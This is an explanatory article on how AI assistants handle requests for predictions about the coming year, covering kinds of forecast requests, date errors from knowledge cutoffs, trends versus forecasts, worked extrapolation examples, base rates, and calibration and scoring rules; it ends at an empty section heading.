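# How an AI assistant should answer requests for predictions about next year

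## What people ask for when they ask about next year

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily. People mostly bring them writing, coding and factual questions, but they also ask about the future, such as who will win an election, where mortgage rates will be by spring, or whether a line of work is safe. A forecast is a claim about a future event or quantity that can turn out true or false, ideally stated with a probability. Forecasting research has established ways to state and score predictions, and in the last few years researchers have applied these methods to language models.

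People who ask an assistant "How will AI change jobs next year?" in December 2026 may want different things. A careers adviser preparing a school talk might want a summary of what is already under way. The adviser needs trend statements, which are claims about what has been happening up to now and are already true or false when the assistant makes them. The owner of a call centre who has a budget to finish wants a number to plan by. A trade union's researcher may want a list of possibilities, including unlikely ones, to avoid being surprised. For a 23-year-old choosing between two training courses, the forecast matters only if it would change their choice.

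Some people ask for fun. The Washington Times (2025) reported a Pew survey on astrology, tarot and fortune tellers in which 20% of Americans said they turn to them mostly for amusement and 10% because they believe the insights mean something. Fortune's *We talked to 12 tarot card readers who are using AI* (2026) reports that tarot readers now use AI to interpret the cards, though the AI often has little information about the person's history. A playful request can look identical to an earnest one, and the survey suggests that a fair number of people are in earnest.

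Somebody who asks how AI will "change" jobs may be thinking of layoffs, pay, or just what fills the working day. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes a survey of about 9,700 users of Claude, the company's assistant. Over a third of them expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks in twelve months' time. That is a belief about what AI could do, and employers may or may not act on it. The respondents are also heavy users, and some 30% of them work in computing and mathematics, against 4% of US workers.

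### Five kinds of request

Requests about next year come in roughly five kinds, and each calls for a different form of answer.

- A single event: "Will US unemployment go above 5% in 2027?" The outcome is yes or no, so one probability is a complete forecast.
- A quantity: "How many people will work in call centres at the end of 2027?" One figure will almost certainly be off by something, and a range says more.
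- An open list: "What are the top trends for 2027?" The sender has left it to the assistant to decide what the forecasts are about.
- A personal outcome: "Will I still have my job next December?" Most of the relevant facts are in the sender's head.
- A conditional: "If rates fall, what happens to rents?" If rates do not fall, there is nothing to check.

The request about AI and jobs is worded as a request for an open list, but the person asking may want any of the five kinds. Researchers have concentrated on the kinds that are easiest to score. *FOReCAst* (2025), for instance, is a benchmark with three question types: yes or no, the date by which something will happen, and a numerical estimate. Since a date is also a quantity, the benchmark covers single events and quantities but has no separate type for the other kinds.

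An assistant can break an open list into single events. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a system that starts from as little as a topic name, such as "Automotive". It gathers trends from recent sources, writes candidate events with a title, a description and a timeframe, and then gives each a probability. The paper reports 150 forecasts on 15 topics, made in February 2024 and checked that October. But a list of "top" trends also implies that the items on it matter more than the ones left off, and the probability of a single event doesn't measure that.

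Personal outcomes have the opposite difficulty, since the question is clear but the evidence is private. In the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines asking an AI whether to marry someone. The AI reads the texts and emails it is allowed to see and replies that the couple has an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. Without those messages, an assistant has little more than a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. But people do volunteer personal details. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of them read 400 conversations in which the user was mainly sharing feelings or reflections. Nearly all of the 400 also contained a request, and the user's disclosures made a specific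 answer possible.

A conditional question can be about how likely an outcome is in the futures where the condition holds, or about what the condition itself would cause. In Alexander's example, a US party is choosing between a left-wing and a more centrist candidate for president. A forecaster might give the left-winger the better chance of winning "if nominated" only because a party would be more likely to nominate such a person during an economic crisis, when voters would be turning on the incumbents anyway. The centrist might still do better in any given state of the economy. The question about rents has the same ambiguity. Central banks often cut rates because the economy is weakening, so the futures in which rates fall include many in which rents are soft because tenants have lost income. P(rents fall | rates fall) counts all those futures. A landlord who wants to know what the cut itself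 would do needs a causal estimate, with the rest of the economy held fixed. Rate cuts can make falling rents a likelier forecast even if the cut itself would push rents up. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, added a causal option after Alexander sent it a draft of the essay.

### How often people ask

The large studies of chatbot use sort conversations by topic, purpose or occupation, and a request for a prediction can fall under almost any of these categories. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a count. It used classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million real prompts from 2023 to 2025. About 40% of the prompts sought information, and 60% of those were "analytical", meaning they called for more than looking up a fact. The annotation guidelines list predictions ("Will X happen") as one type of analytical question, alongside how-to questions, comparisons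 and advice, but the study does not count the types separately. Predictions therefore make up at most about a quarter of all prompts, and the true share must be far lower. The study also tested three models and found that their answers often default to a US point of view, which is awkward when a question about jobs names no country.

Other studies provide only indirect evidence. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that can search the web, sorts user intent into nine categories, including factual lookup, analysis and recommendation, but none is called prediction. Google sorted 15 million interactions with its AI products by occupation, work task and everyday activity. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, with a rise of about 20% in states that held primaries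 in May. These conversations presumably mix questions about who will win with questions about who is running.

Singulariki's *What people actually ask AI to do*, which displays Anthropic's usage data, lists "speculative and aleatory activities" at 0.64% of sampled conversations. Aleatory means dependent on chance, so this category may be mostly betting, but we have only the label to judge by. Financial guidance, at 4.31%, must also include many questions about future prices. Requests for predictions are probably a small share of use, though nobody has measured the share. Even a small share would still be a lot of people, because the Gemini app alone has over 900 million monthly users.

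### What a model has to work with

To answer the request about jobs, a model can draw on its training data, which contain little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. If the assistant has a search tool, the model can also read newer pages. It can use today's date too, if someone supplies it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complain that the model has the year wrong, and one reply explains that a language model has no clock. It can get the date from a tool or from text that the developer puts before the conversation. Otherwise it has to infer the date from its training data, and its guess tends to be too early.

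Most requests hardly depend on the current date, but a model needs it to know which year "next year" means. Suppose a model whose training data end in 2025 receives the request in December 2026 with no date attached. It may assume that the current year is 2025 and make forecasts for 2026, when many of the predicted events have already happened or failed to happen. Search does not reliably correct this error, because the model may search for "AI jobs forecast 2026" and find predictions from the previous winter, which seem to confirm that it has the right year.

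Widely used products have made this kind of mistake. In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, gave the year as 2024. Google fixed that, but in January 2026 the same feature answered that 2027 was not next year (Landymore, 2026, *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*). One version of the answer correctly gave the current year as 2026 and then named 2028 as the next. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No" before correcting themselves, while Gemini 3 got it right. Claude's reply included the correct date, 15 January 2026, beside the wrong conclusion, so supplying the date is necessary but not always enough. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, but writing "in 2027" instead of "next year" is still an easy and worthwhile safeguard because it lets the reader catch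 the mistake at once.

"Next year" is ambiguous for people too. In December it usually means the coming calendar year. In Anthropic's survey, which opened in April 2026, it meant the twelve months from the day of answering, so those expectations can be checked in the spring of 2027.

### Markets, platforms and superforecasters

People were making careful forecasts long before chatbots, and AI forecasters borrow heavily from their methods. On a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a roughly 30% chance of the event. Traders can make money by forecasting accurately, but also by finding questions whose fine print differs from what people assumed they meant.

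Users of a forecasting platform such as Metaculus submit probabilities, which the platform pools into one crowd forecast. Each question comes with resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reproduces a platform question close to the one about jobs: "Will AI doctors replace human doctors by the end of 2023?" The question opened in July 2023, and the crowd forecast was 7.3% a quarter of the way through, 8.7% at the halfway point and 10.2% near the end. The answer was no. The question is easy to settle because it is about such a drastic change, but its answer doesn't help a doctor who wonders whether AI will take over the paperwork.

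Superforecasters, a term made famous by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, are people chosen for a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, few institutions use them because a team might take weeks over one question and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

### An assistant and a forecasting system

An ordinary assistant given the request about jobs typically runs a couple of searches at most and writes one answer in under a minute. A forecasting system can use the same model but adds a scaffold, a program that makes the model complete a long research routine before answering.

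Part of a scaffold is instructions to the model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as a superforecaster, look for comparable past events, start from their base rate and consult existing human forecasts on sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. *ForecastCompass* (2026) splits the work into two sessions. In the first, the model breaks the question into the factors that will drive the outcome. In the second, it uses those factors to plan a limited number of searches, receives notes on reasoning errors to avoid, and then gives a probability. Some systems also run the model several times on the same question and average the results, much as Metaculus combines its users' forecasts.

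Alexander's trial shows what this adds. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and he wanted to know its chances. Since a forecasting system needs a precise question, he asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are further runs of the model that each do part of the job. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned 7%, with 212 sources. Its explanation listed several obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project's own plan puts products at least five to seven years away. Few people will keep using a preventive spray against a mild illness. The US also does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to demonstrate a fall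 even if one happened.

A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but this is a single question, nobody will know the outcome until 2040, and three forecasters who read the same literature can share the same mistake. The last hurdle in the explanation also makes the 7% partly a forecast about record-keeping, which readers of the headline number probably don't have in mind.

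Astral Codex Ten puts standard assistants about 9 to 12 months behind specialised systems in accuracy. To narrow the gap, it suggests prompting the assistant to think like a superforecaster, give a probability and, if the question is badly formed, rewrite it and check the new version with the user before answering. The rewriting may be the most valuable part. Alexander had already done it himself when he turned a general curiosity about a charity into a question with a threshold and a deadline. "How will AI change jobs next year?" has neither, and most people will send it to an ordinary assistant unchanged.

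### What a designer has to settle

Anyone working out how an assistant should handle that request has to decide whether the answer should separate what is already happening from what the model expects, and admit where it is only extending a trend. They have to choose between "likely", "70%" and "between 60 and 80%", which tell the reader different things, and decide how much to say about what would prove the answer wrong. They also have to decide whether the assistant should answer such a loose request straight away, ask which jobs and which country the user means, or politely decline. They need to know whether things the model gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and whether whatever skill models show on questions a few weeks out lasts for a whole year. A developer wants to know whether the answers are any good before releasing the model, but the figures for 2027 will not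 be complete until early 2028, and by then a newer model will probably be answering the question.

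## Current trends, extrapolations and forecasts

An assistant asked about jobs might well say, "AI agents will spread through offices in 2027." An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a task with many steps. The assistant's sentence could mean four different things, though its future tense and date make it look like a forecast.

A prediction that AI agents will "spread through offices" in 2027 may only describe an existing trend. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026) describes agents as already moving into everyday company work. It cites a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese companies had deployed agents in their technology or IT departments, compared with 69% of the global sample. If "spread through offices" means only this kind of deployment, the prediction was already true before 2027.

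An AI assistant's prediction about next year may be an extrapolation, which assumes that a past pattern will continue. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If that share rose by another 13 percentage points, it would reach 53% in 2027.

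A forecast may depart from the trend. Among smaller organisations in the same survey, the share stayed at 22%, so somebody who expects it to reach 30% next year needs a reason to expect a change, such as a sharp fall in the price of agents.

A request may also introduce a scenario, which describes a possible future without claiming how likely it is. For example, a user might write, "Suppose agents take over most office work in 2027. Who would still be able to pay a mortgage?" A bank might want to think that through even if it considers the premise far-fetched.

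### Hard cases

Some statements are hard to classify as trends or forecasts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20% reported using it and 20 to 23% expected to. Reported use is a trend. Expected use is also a trend if it describes what managers believed at the time, but it becomes a forecast when someone treats the share who expect to use AI as the share who will.

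Statements about the present can be uncertain too. "More American firms use AI this December than last December" is already true or false, although the figures may not be out yet. An assistant can reasonably give it a probability, but it is still a trend statement, because nothing that happens in 2027 can change the answer. When a legislature has passed a law that is due to take effect on 1 January, saying that it will take effect on time is still a forecast, though usually a very safe one.

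Whether a forecast extrapolates a trend or departs from it depends on the reasoning behind it, which the wording alone may not reveal. For example, one forecaster gets to 53% by adding 13 points to 40%, while another reaches the same figure by studying companies' budgets. If they learn that the budgets have shrunk, only the second has an obvious reason to revise the forecast.

Scenarios cause the most trouble in public. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo puts US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index 38% below its peak. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* attributes a sharp fall in technology shares the following Monday to the essay, though new AI tools were already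 worrying investors. The Dow Jones index lost 1.7% that day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes Citrini as "forecasting" defaults. He also reports a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which compared the scenario with current data, including an 11% yearly rise in job postings for software engineers.

These readers were not entirely careless. The preface also expresses the hope that readers will be better prepared for "left tail risks", meaning bad outcomes with a low probability, which is already a faint claim about likelihood. Exact figures add to the impression that somebody has estimated something. Yet the essay gives no probability, so nobody can score it if unemployment in June 2028 turns out to be 5%. An assistant that includes such a story in an answer about next year should therefore either give it a probability or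 say that it has not estimated one.

### Predicting what has already happened

An answer can also predict something that has already happened. For example, an assistant might write in December 2026 that "most professionals will start using AI every week in 2027". Xinhua cites a survey by the recruitment platform Zhaopin and several universities in which 97.5% of professionals already used AI every week, though the respondents may be keener on AI than most.

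Readers rarely notice when a forecast only describes the present, because it sounds sensible and matches what they see around them. It also does well when someone checks it a year later, so a forecaster could build an impressive record without predicting anything.

Stale training data make the mistake likely. A model with a knowledge cutoff in 2025 was trained on many articles that discuss 2026 as the future and hardly any that discuss it as the past, so it most easily produces the predictions in those articles. Some evidence suggests that giving the model today's date doesn't affect every part of its behaviour.

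*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as the present in two ways. The researchers asked the model for the current year, and they also gave it fragments such as "In 2026 there" and checked whether the most likely next word was a past form like "was" or a present or future form like "will". The model's implied present is the year at which past forms stop being more likely. The researchers then told a small model, trained to use such information, that the current year was each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn. It named the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. The best tense result among the other models tested was 53.3%, from a model that named the year correctly every time.

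Most of those target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, which is a much harder test than moving a model forward by a year or two. The models were also far smaller than those behind today's leading assistants, and choosing a verb is a different task from making a forecast. Still, the result fits well with the failure in which a model can state the date correctly and then write about last year's events as if they hadn't happened yet.

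An assistant should look up the latest figure and give it, with its date, beside the prediction. In the Zhaopin survey, for example, 47.8% of professionals used AI daily. If the assistant includes that figure when it predicts that "more than half will use it daily by next November", the reader can see how much change it is forecasting.

### Extrapolating from five numbers

A hypothetical example shows what careful extrapolation involves. Suppose a country's spending on office software grew by 12, 8, 15, 5 and 10% in the last five years. How much will it grow next year?

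The mean is (12 + 8 + 15 + 5 + 10) / 5 = 10%. The yearly figures differ from it by 2, −2, 5, −5 and 0 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 58. Dividing 58 by four, one less than the number of years, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 3.8 points, which measures how much growth varies from year to year.

A single figure of 10% would hide this variation. An 80% prediction interval is a range built to contain the next value 80% of the time, provided the assumptions hold. Here it is

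10 ± 1.533 × 3.81 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 3.6 to 16.4%.

Inside the square root, the 1 stands for next year's variation and the 1/5 for the uncertainty in a mean calculated from only five years. The multiplier 1.533 comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the spread, also estimated from only five years. The same distribution gives a chance of about 85% that growth will be above 5%, since that threshold is 5 points below the mean, or 1.2 times the combined spread of 4.17 points.

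The simplest baseline for comparing these results is no change, which can mean unchanged spending (0% growth) or an unchanged growth rate (again 10%, because last year's rate happened to equal the mean). When each rule is used to predict years two to five from only the earlier years, the root mean squared error is 10.2 percentage points for unchanged spending, 6.9 for an unchanged growth rate and 4.6 for the average growth rate of the years so far. The average is the most accurate on this series, but four years is a very small test.

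The table shows how much depends on the assumption behind the number.

| Assumption | Central figure | 80% interval | Chance of growth above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth varies around a stable mean, estimated from five years | 10% | 3.6 to 16.4% | 85% |
| The same, but treating the estimated mean and spread as exact | 10% | 5.1 to 14.9% | 91% |
| Growth drifts from last year's rate, with no tendency to return to a mean | 10% | −0.6 to 20.6% | 75% |

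All three rows have the same central figure, so an answer of "about 10%" would not distinguish them. The 85% depends on the assumption that next year will be a fresh draw from the same stable pattern as the last five. The calculation puts the chance of zero or negative growth below 4%, but none of those five years contained a slump, so they give very little information about bad years.

Extrapolating from real data brings further problems. Weekly AI use in the Zhaopin survey rose by 19.3 points in a year to 97.5%, and another such rise would put it at an impossible 116.8%. The share of large organisations that are scaling agents is 40%. It would reach 53% next year if it rose by the same number of points again, but 59% if it grew by the same proportion.

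Sometimes the survey question behind a trend changes. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about "any business function". The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* had used the old question to estimate that AI use, weighted by firms' employment, had slipped to 11%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question and gives 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, also weighted by employment. Much of that jump must come from the wording, so a forecast that extrapolates from the two figures will predict far too much growth.

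### Base rates and the status quo

Experienced forecasters tend to start by assuming that little will change. Many forecast questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and often it doesn't. The Census survey is a modest example. According to the working paper, 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, and firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. By early May it was 19.8%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the firms' expectations. Assuming little change was therefore a reasonable forecast even for a rapidly developing technology, although the six months had not ended and the firms' expectations may have proved more accurate by then.

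Metaculus builds this habit into the prompt it gives its own bots for yes-or-no questions. Each bot receives the question, its resolution criteria, a summary of the news and today's date. Before answering, it has to write down four things:

- (a) how much time is left until the outcome is known
- (b) what the outcome would be if nothing changed
- (c) a scenario that leads to No
- (d) a scenario that leads to Yes

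The prompt then includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since "the world changes slowly most of the time". The bot gives its probability only after that.

Suppose the question is whether at least half of large organisations will report scaling AI agents in McKinsey's 2027 survey. If the survey appears in August again, there are about eight months left. With no change, the share stays at 40% and the answer is No. The answer could also be No if agents turn out to cost more than they save and companies stop expanding them. It could be Yes if the share rises by another 13 points, to 53%. Step (b) is ambiguous here because the share has been rising, so the status quo could mean the current level, which gives No, or the current pace, which gives Yes. One yearly rise is weak evidence of a steady pace, so a probability close to 50% seems reasonable.

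A base rate measures how often things change, which the status quo leaves out. In the invented series, growth exceeded 5% in four years out of five, which gives a base rate of 80%. With so few cases, statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the count, giving 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. For the question about agents, the forecaster first has to decide which events are comparable. Past changes in the same survey are the closest match, but there are few of them. The spread of email or cloud computing provides more years of data but is less similar. Giving both rates is more honest than picking the one that supports a preferred answer.

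Telling a model to use base rates seems to do little for its accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved after the models' training. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models averaged about 0.21. A prompt that asked for the historical frequency of similar events first improved the score by 0.011, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested. A prompt to use formal Bayesian reasoning, updating a probability with each piece of evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, which was significant. Newer models may respond differently. Including a base rate in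 the answer still helps the reader, because it shows where the forecast started.

### What a language model adds to a time-series method

If a formula can extrapolate and a count can supply a base rate, what is the language model for? Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. For most of them the existing forecast came from a prediction market or a crowd. For 520 questions about economic data, armed conflict, Wikipedia, weather and share prices, it came from an average of standard statistical methods:

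- Persistence carries the latest value forward.
- Exponential smoothing averages past values, with more weight on recent ones.
- ARIMA predicts from recent values and recent errors.
- A local-level model treats each observation as a noisy reading of a slowly drifting level.

Each method produced a probability for the event, and the methods for the conflict questions also included a model for counts. Four language models then made forecasts without seeing the statistical ones or searching the web.

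The researchers combined the two by moving the existing forecast part of the way towards the language model's. If g is the existing probability, f the model's and λ the fraction of the gap to close, the combined forecast is g + λ(f − g). With g at 70%, f at 55% and λ at 0.2, the result is 67%. The system learned λ from questions that had already resolved. A model that is less accurate overall can still improve the existing forecast if its probabilities tend to be lower when the existing ones are too high, and higher when they are too low.

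Across all the questions, the best language model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but the combination scored 3.35% better than they did. On the 520 statistical questions, the score improved from 0.1737 to 0.1691. Most of the clear benefit came from 214 questions on economic data, where the score improved from 0.1678 to 0.1600. The gains on conflict and Wikipedia questions were too uncertain to count on, and there was almost no gain on weather or share prices. The share-price score stayed at about 0.24, close to the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would produce.

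Language models plausibly help with economic series because they have information about the economy that is not in the numbers, but the study doesn't test this. The models were fairly small, with knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2024. The researchers already knew the outcomes of the questions, so some relevant information may have been in the training data. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero. Today's assistants are much stronger and can search, so the 25% deficit is probably out of date.

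When the researchers showed the models the existing forecast first, the models' own forecasts moved closer to it, and the value of combining the two fell by about half. An assistant using its own reasoning as a second opinion should therefore make its forecast before looking up the market price or running the extrapolation.

### Should an answer label each kind?

The case for always separating trends from forecasts is that readers can check a trend statement today but have to wait to check a forecast. If a trend statement is wrong, a better source can correct it, but even a well-reasoned forecast may turn out wrong. Separation also makes it easier to notice when something already true is presented as a prediction, because it looks out of place under a heading about 2027. A reader who accepts the 27% and the 40% but doubts the 53% can make a different projection from the same data.

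The objection is that no trend is neutral in an answer about next year. If somebody asks how AI will change jobs and the assistant replies that agents are spreading in large companies, the person will assume that this is going to continue, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention it. Choosing a trend therefore implies a forecast, and the assistant has plenty to choose from. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025 that put AI adoption at about 18%, 41% and 78%, depending on whether the respondents were firms, individual workers or senior business leaders. Under a strict labelling rule, an assistant could pick the most alarming figure, file it under "current trends" and take no responsibility for what it implies.

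Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. An answer that gave only the result for the past three years would suggest that little is coming, while the executives' forecast alone would suggest the start of a decline.

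The objection is right about how people read, and labels alone are weak protection. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the reaction to Citrini's essay with the 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of listeners although the programme occasionally reminded them that it was a play. The answer should therefore keep the labels but also state, after each trend, whether the assistant expects it to continue, and why. It can do this in two sentences, without headings: "Most executives have seen no effect on jobs so far. I expect small cuts next year, mainly through slower hiring." The second sentence commits the assistant to a forecast that readers would otherwise have to guess from the trend.

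## Calibration, and what research finds in language models

Suppose the assistant says there is a 70% chance that US call centres will employ fewer people in December 2027 than they do now. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether 70% was a good number, because a 70% forecast allows for both results. People can check it only as part of a large set of forecasts. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happened, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%.

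Full calibration requires such agreement at every level. Applied to forecasts, the definition in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) is

E[a | q = v] = v for every v from 0 to 1,

where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In words, of all the events that receive the probability v, a share v happens.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader condition, that the probabilities over a chosen set of events should add up to the number of those events that happen. If an assistant gives a trade union's researcher probabilities for ten possible changes in 2027, and they add up to 3.2, the researcher should expect about three of the changes, without knowing which. This condition works even when no two forecasts share a number, but it lets errors cancel out. Forecasts that are too high for office jobs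 and too low for care work can look calibrated when pooled. Anyone who claims that forecasts are calibrated should therefore say which set of questions they mean.

### Accuracy, discrimination and confidence

Accuracy here means the share of questions the forecaster got right when any probability above 50% counts as a yes, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged.

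Confidence is how close a stated probability is to 0 or 100%. On a factual question, it usually means the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. High confidence can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the outcomes.

### Scoring rules

With p for each stated probability, y for each outcome (1 or 0) and N for the number of questions, the three common measures are:

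- Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²
- Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (n/N) × |average forecast − share that happened|, where the sum runs over groups of similar forecasts, often ten equal bins from 0 to 100%, and n is the number of forecasts in a group

Lower is better for all three. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is b and states q, the expected score is

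b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = b. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for saying 100%. The expected logarithmic score is −b ln q − (1 − b) ln(1 − q). Its slope, −b/q + (1 − b)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = b, which is the minimum.

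The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, though it looks just as sensible, because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, because anyone who knows the overall share of yes answers can get a perfect 0 by giving that share as their forecast on every question.

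The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most on confident mistakes. If an event forecast at 1% happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

The Brier score also reflects the losses of people who act on a forecast. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 3, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. This threshold varies between people. For someone with threshold t, let the loss be t for a needless precaution and 1 − t for a missed one. If the event happens after a forecast of q, the people with thresholds above q were unprepared, and the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is (1 − q)²/2. If it does not happen, the average is q²/2. Both are half the Brier penalty.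 *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for training language models by the same kind of averaging. Averaging over thresholds suits a public assistant, which rarely has information about what its users will do with a forecast.

### Four forecasters and the same 100 questions

Imagine 100 questions, of which 30 resolve yes, and four forecasters:

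- The first says 30% every time.
- The second says 80% on 25 questions, of which 20 resolve yes, and 13.3% on the other 75, of which 10 resolve yes.
- The third sorts the questions into the same two groups but says 95% and 2%.
- The fourth says 58% on every question that resolves yes and 52% on every question that resolves no.

| Forecasts | Accuracy | AUC | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
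|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 80% or 13.3% | 85% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.420 |
| 95% or 2% | 85% | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.142 | 0.564 |
| 58% or 52% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.242 | 0.677 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, yet only the second is of much use to someone deciding which events to prepare for. A formula published by Allan Murphy in 1973 separates the two qualities. When all the forecasts within a group are identical,

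Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Forecasters usually call this term "reliability", which is confusing because lower is better. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it grows when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus that share, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it is the same for everyone who answers these questions.

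The first forecaster has one group, so calibration error and resolution are both 0 and the score is 0.21. The second also has a calibration error of 0, but a resolution of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.133 − 0.3)² = 0.083, so the score is 0.21 − 0.083 = 0.127. The third has the same resolution and a calibration error of 0.015. That overconfidence worsens the logarithmic score much more, mainly because of the ten events that happened after a forecast of 2%.

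The fourth forecaster ranks every question correctly but still has the worst scores. Anyone who notices the pattern can read 58% as yes and 52% as no, and will then be right every time. Relabelling can't help the first forecaster, whose answers contain no information about which events are more likely. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards can often fix poor calibration, but fixing poor discrimination requires better evidence or reasoning.

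The fourth row also shows a weakness of ECE, which is that the result depends on how forecasts are grouped. Using ten equal bins puts 52% and 58% together and gives an error of 0.24. Using a separate group for each number would give 0.49.

### Early work on confidence

Early research on calibration in language models mostly used questions that already had answers. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a statement such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". The stated levels were well calibrated, and they remained moderately so on types of problem the model had not been trained on. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, and used the probability a model assigned to the word "true" as its confidence.

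Later work examined the effect of preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after this training. The same year, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence such models stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the stated confidence was still too high.

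### Training for calibration

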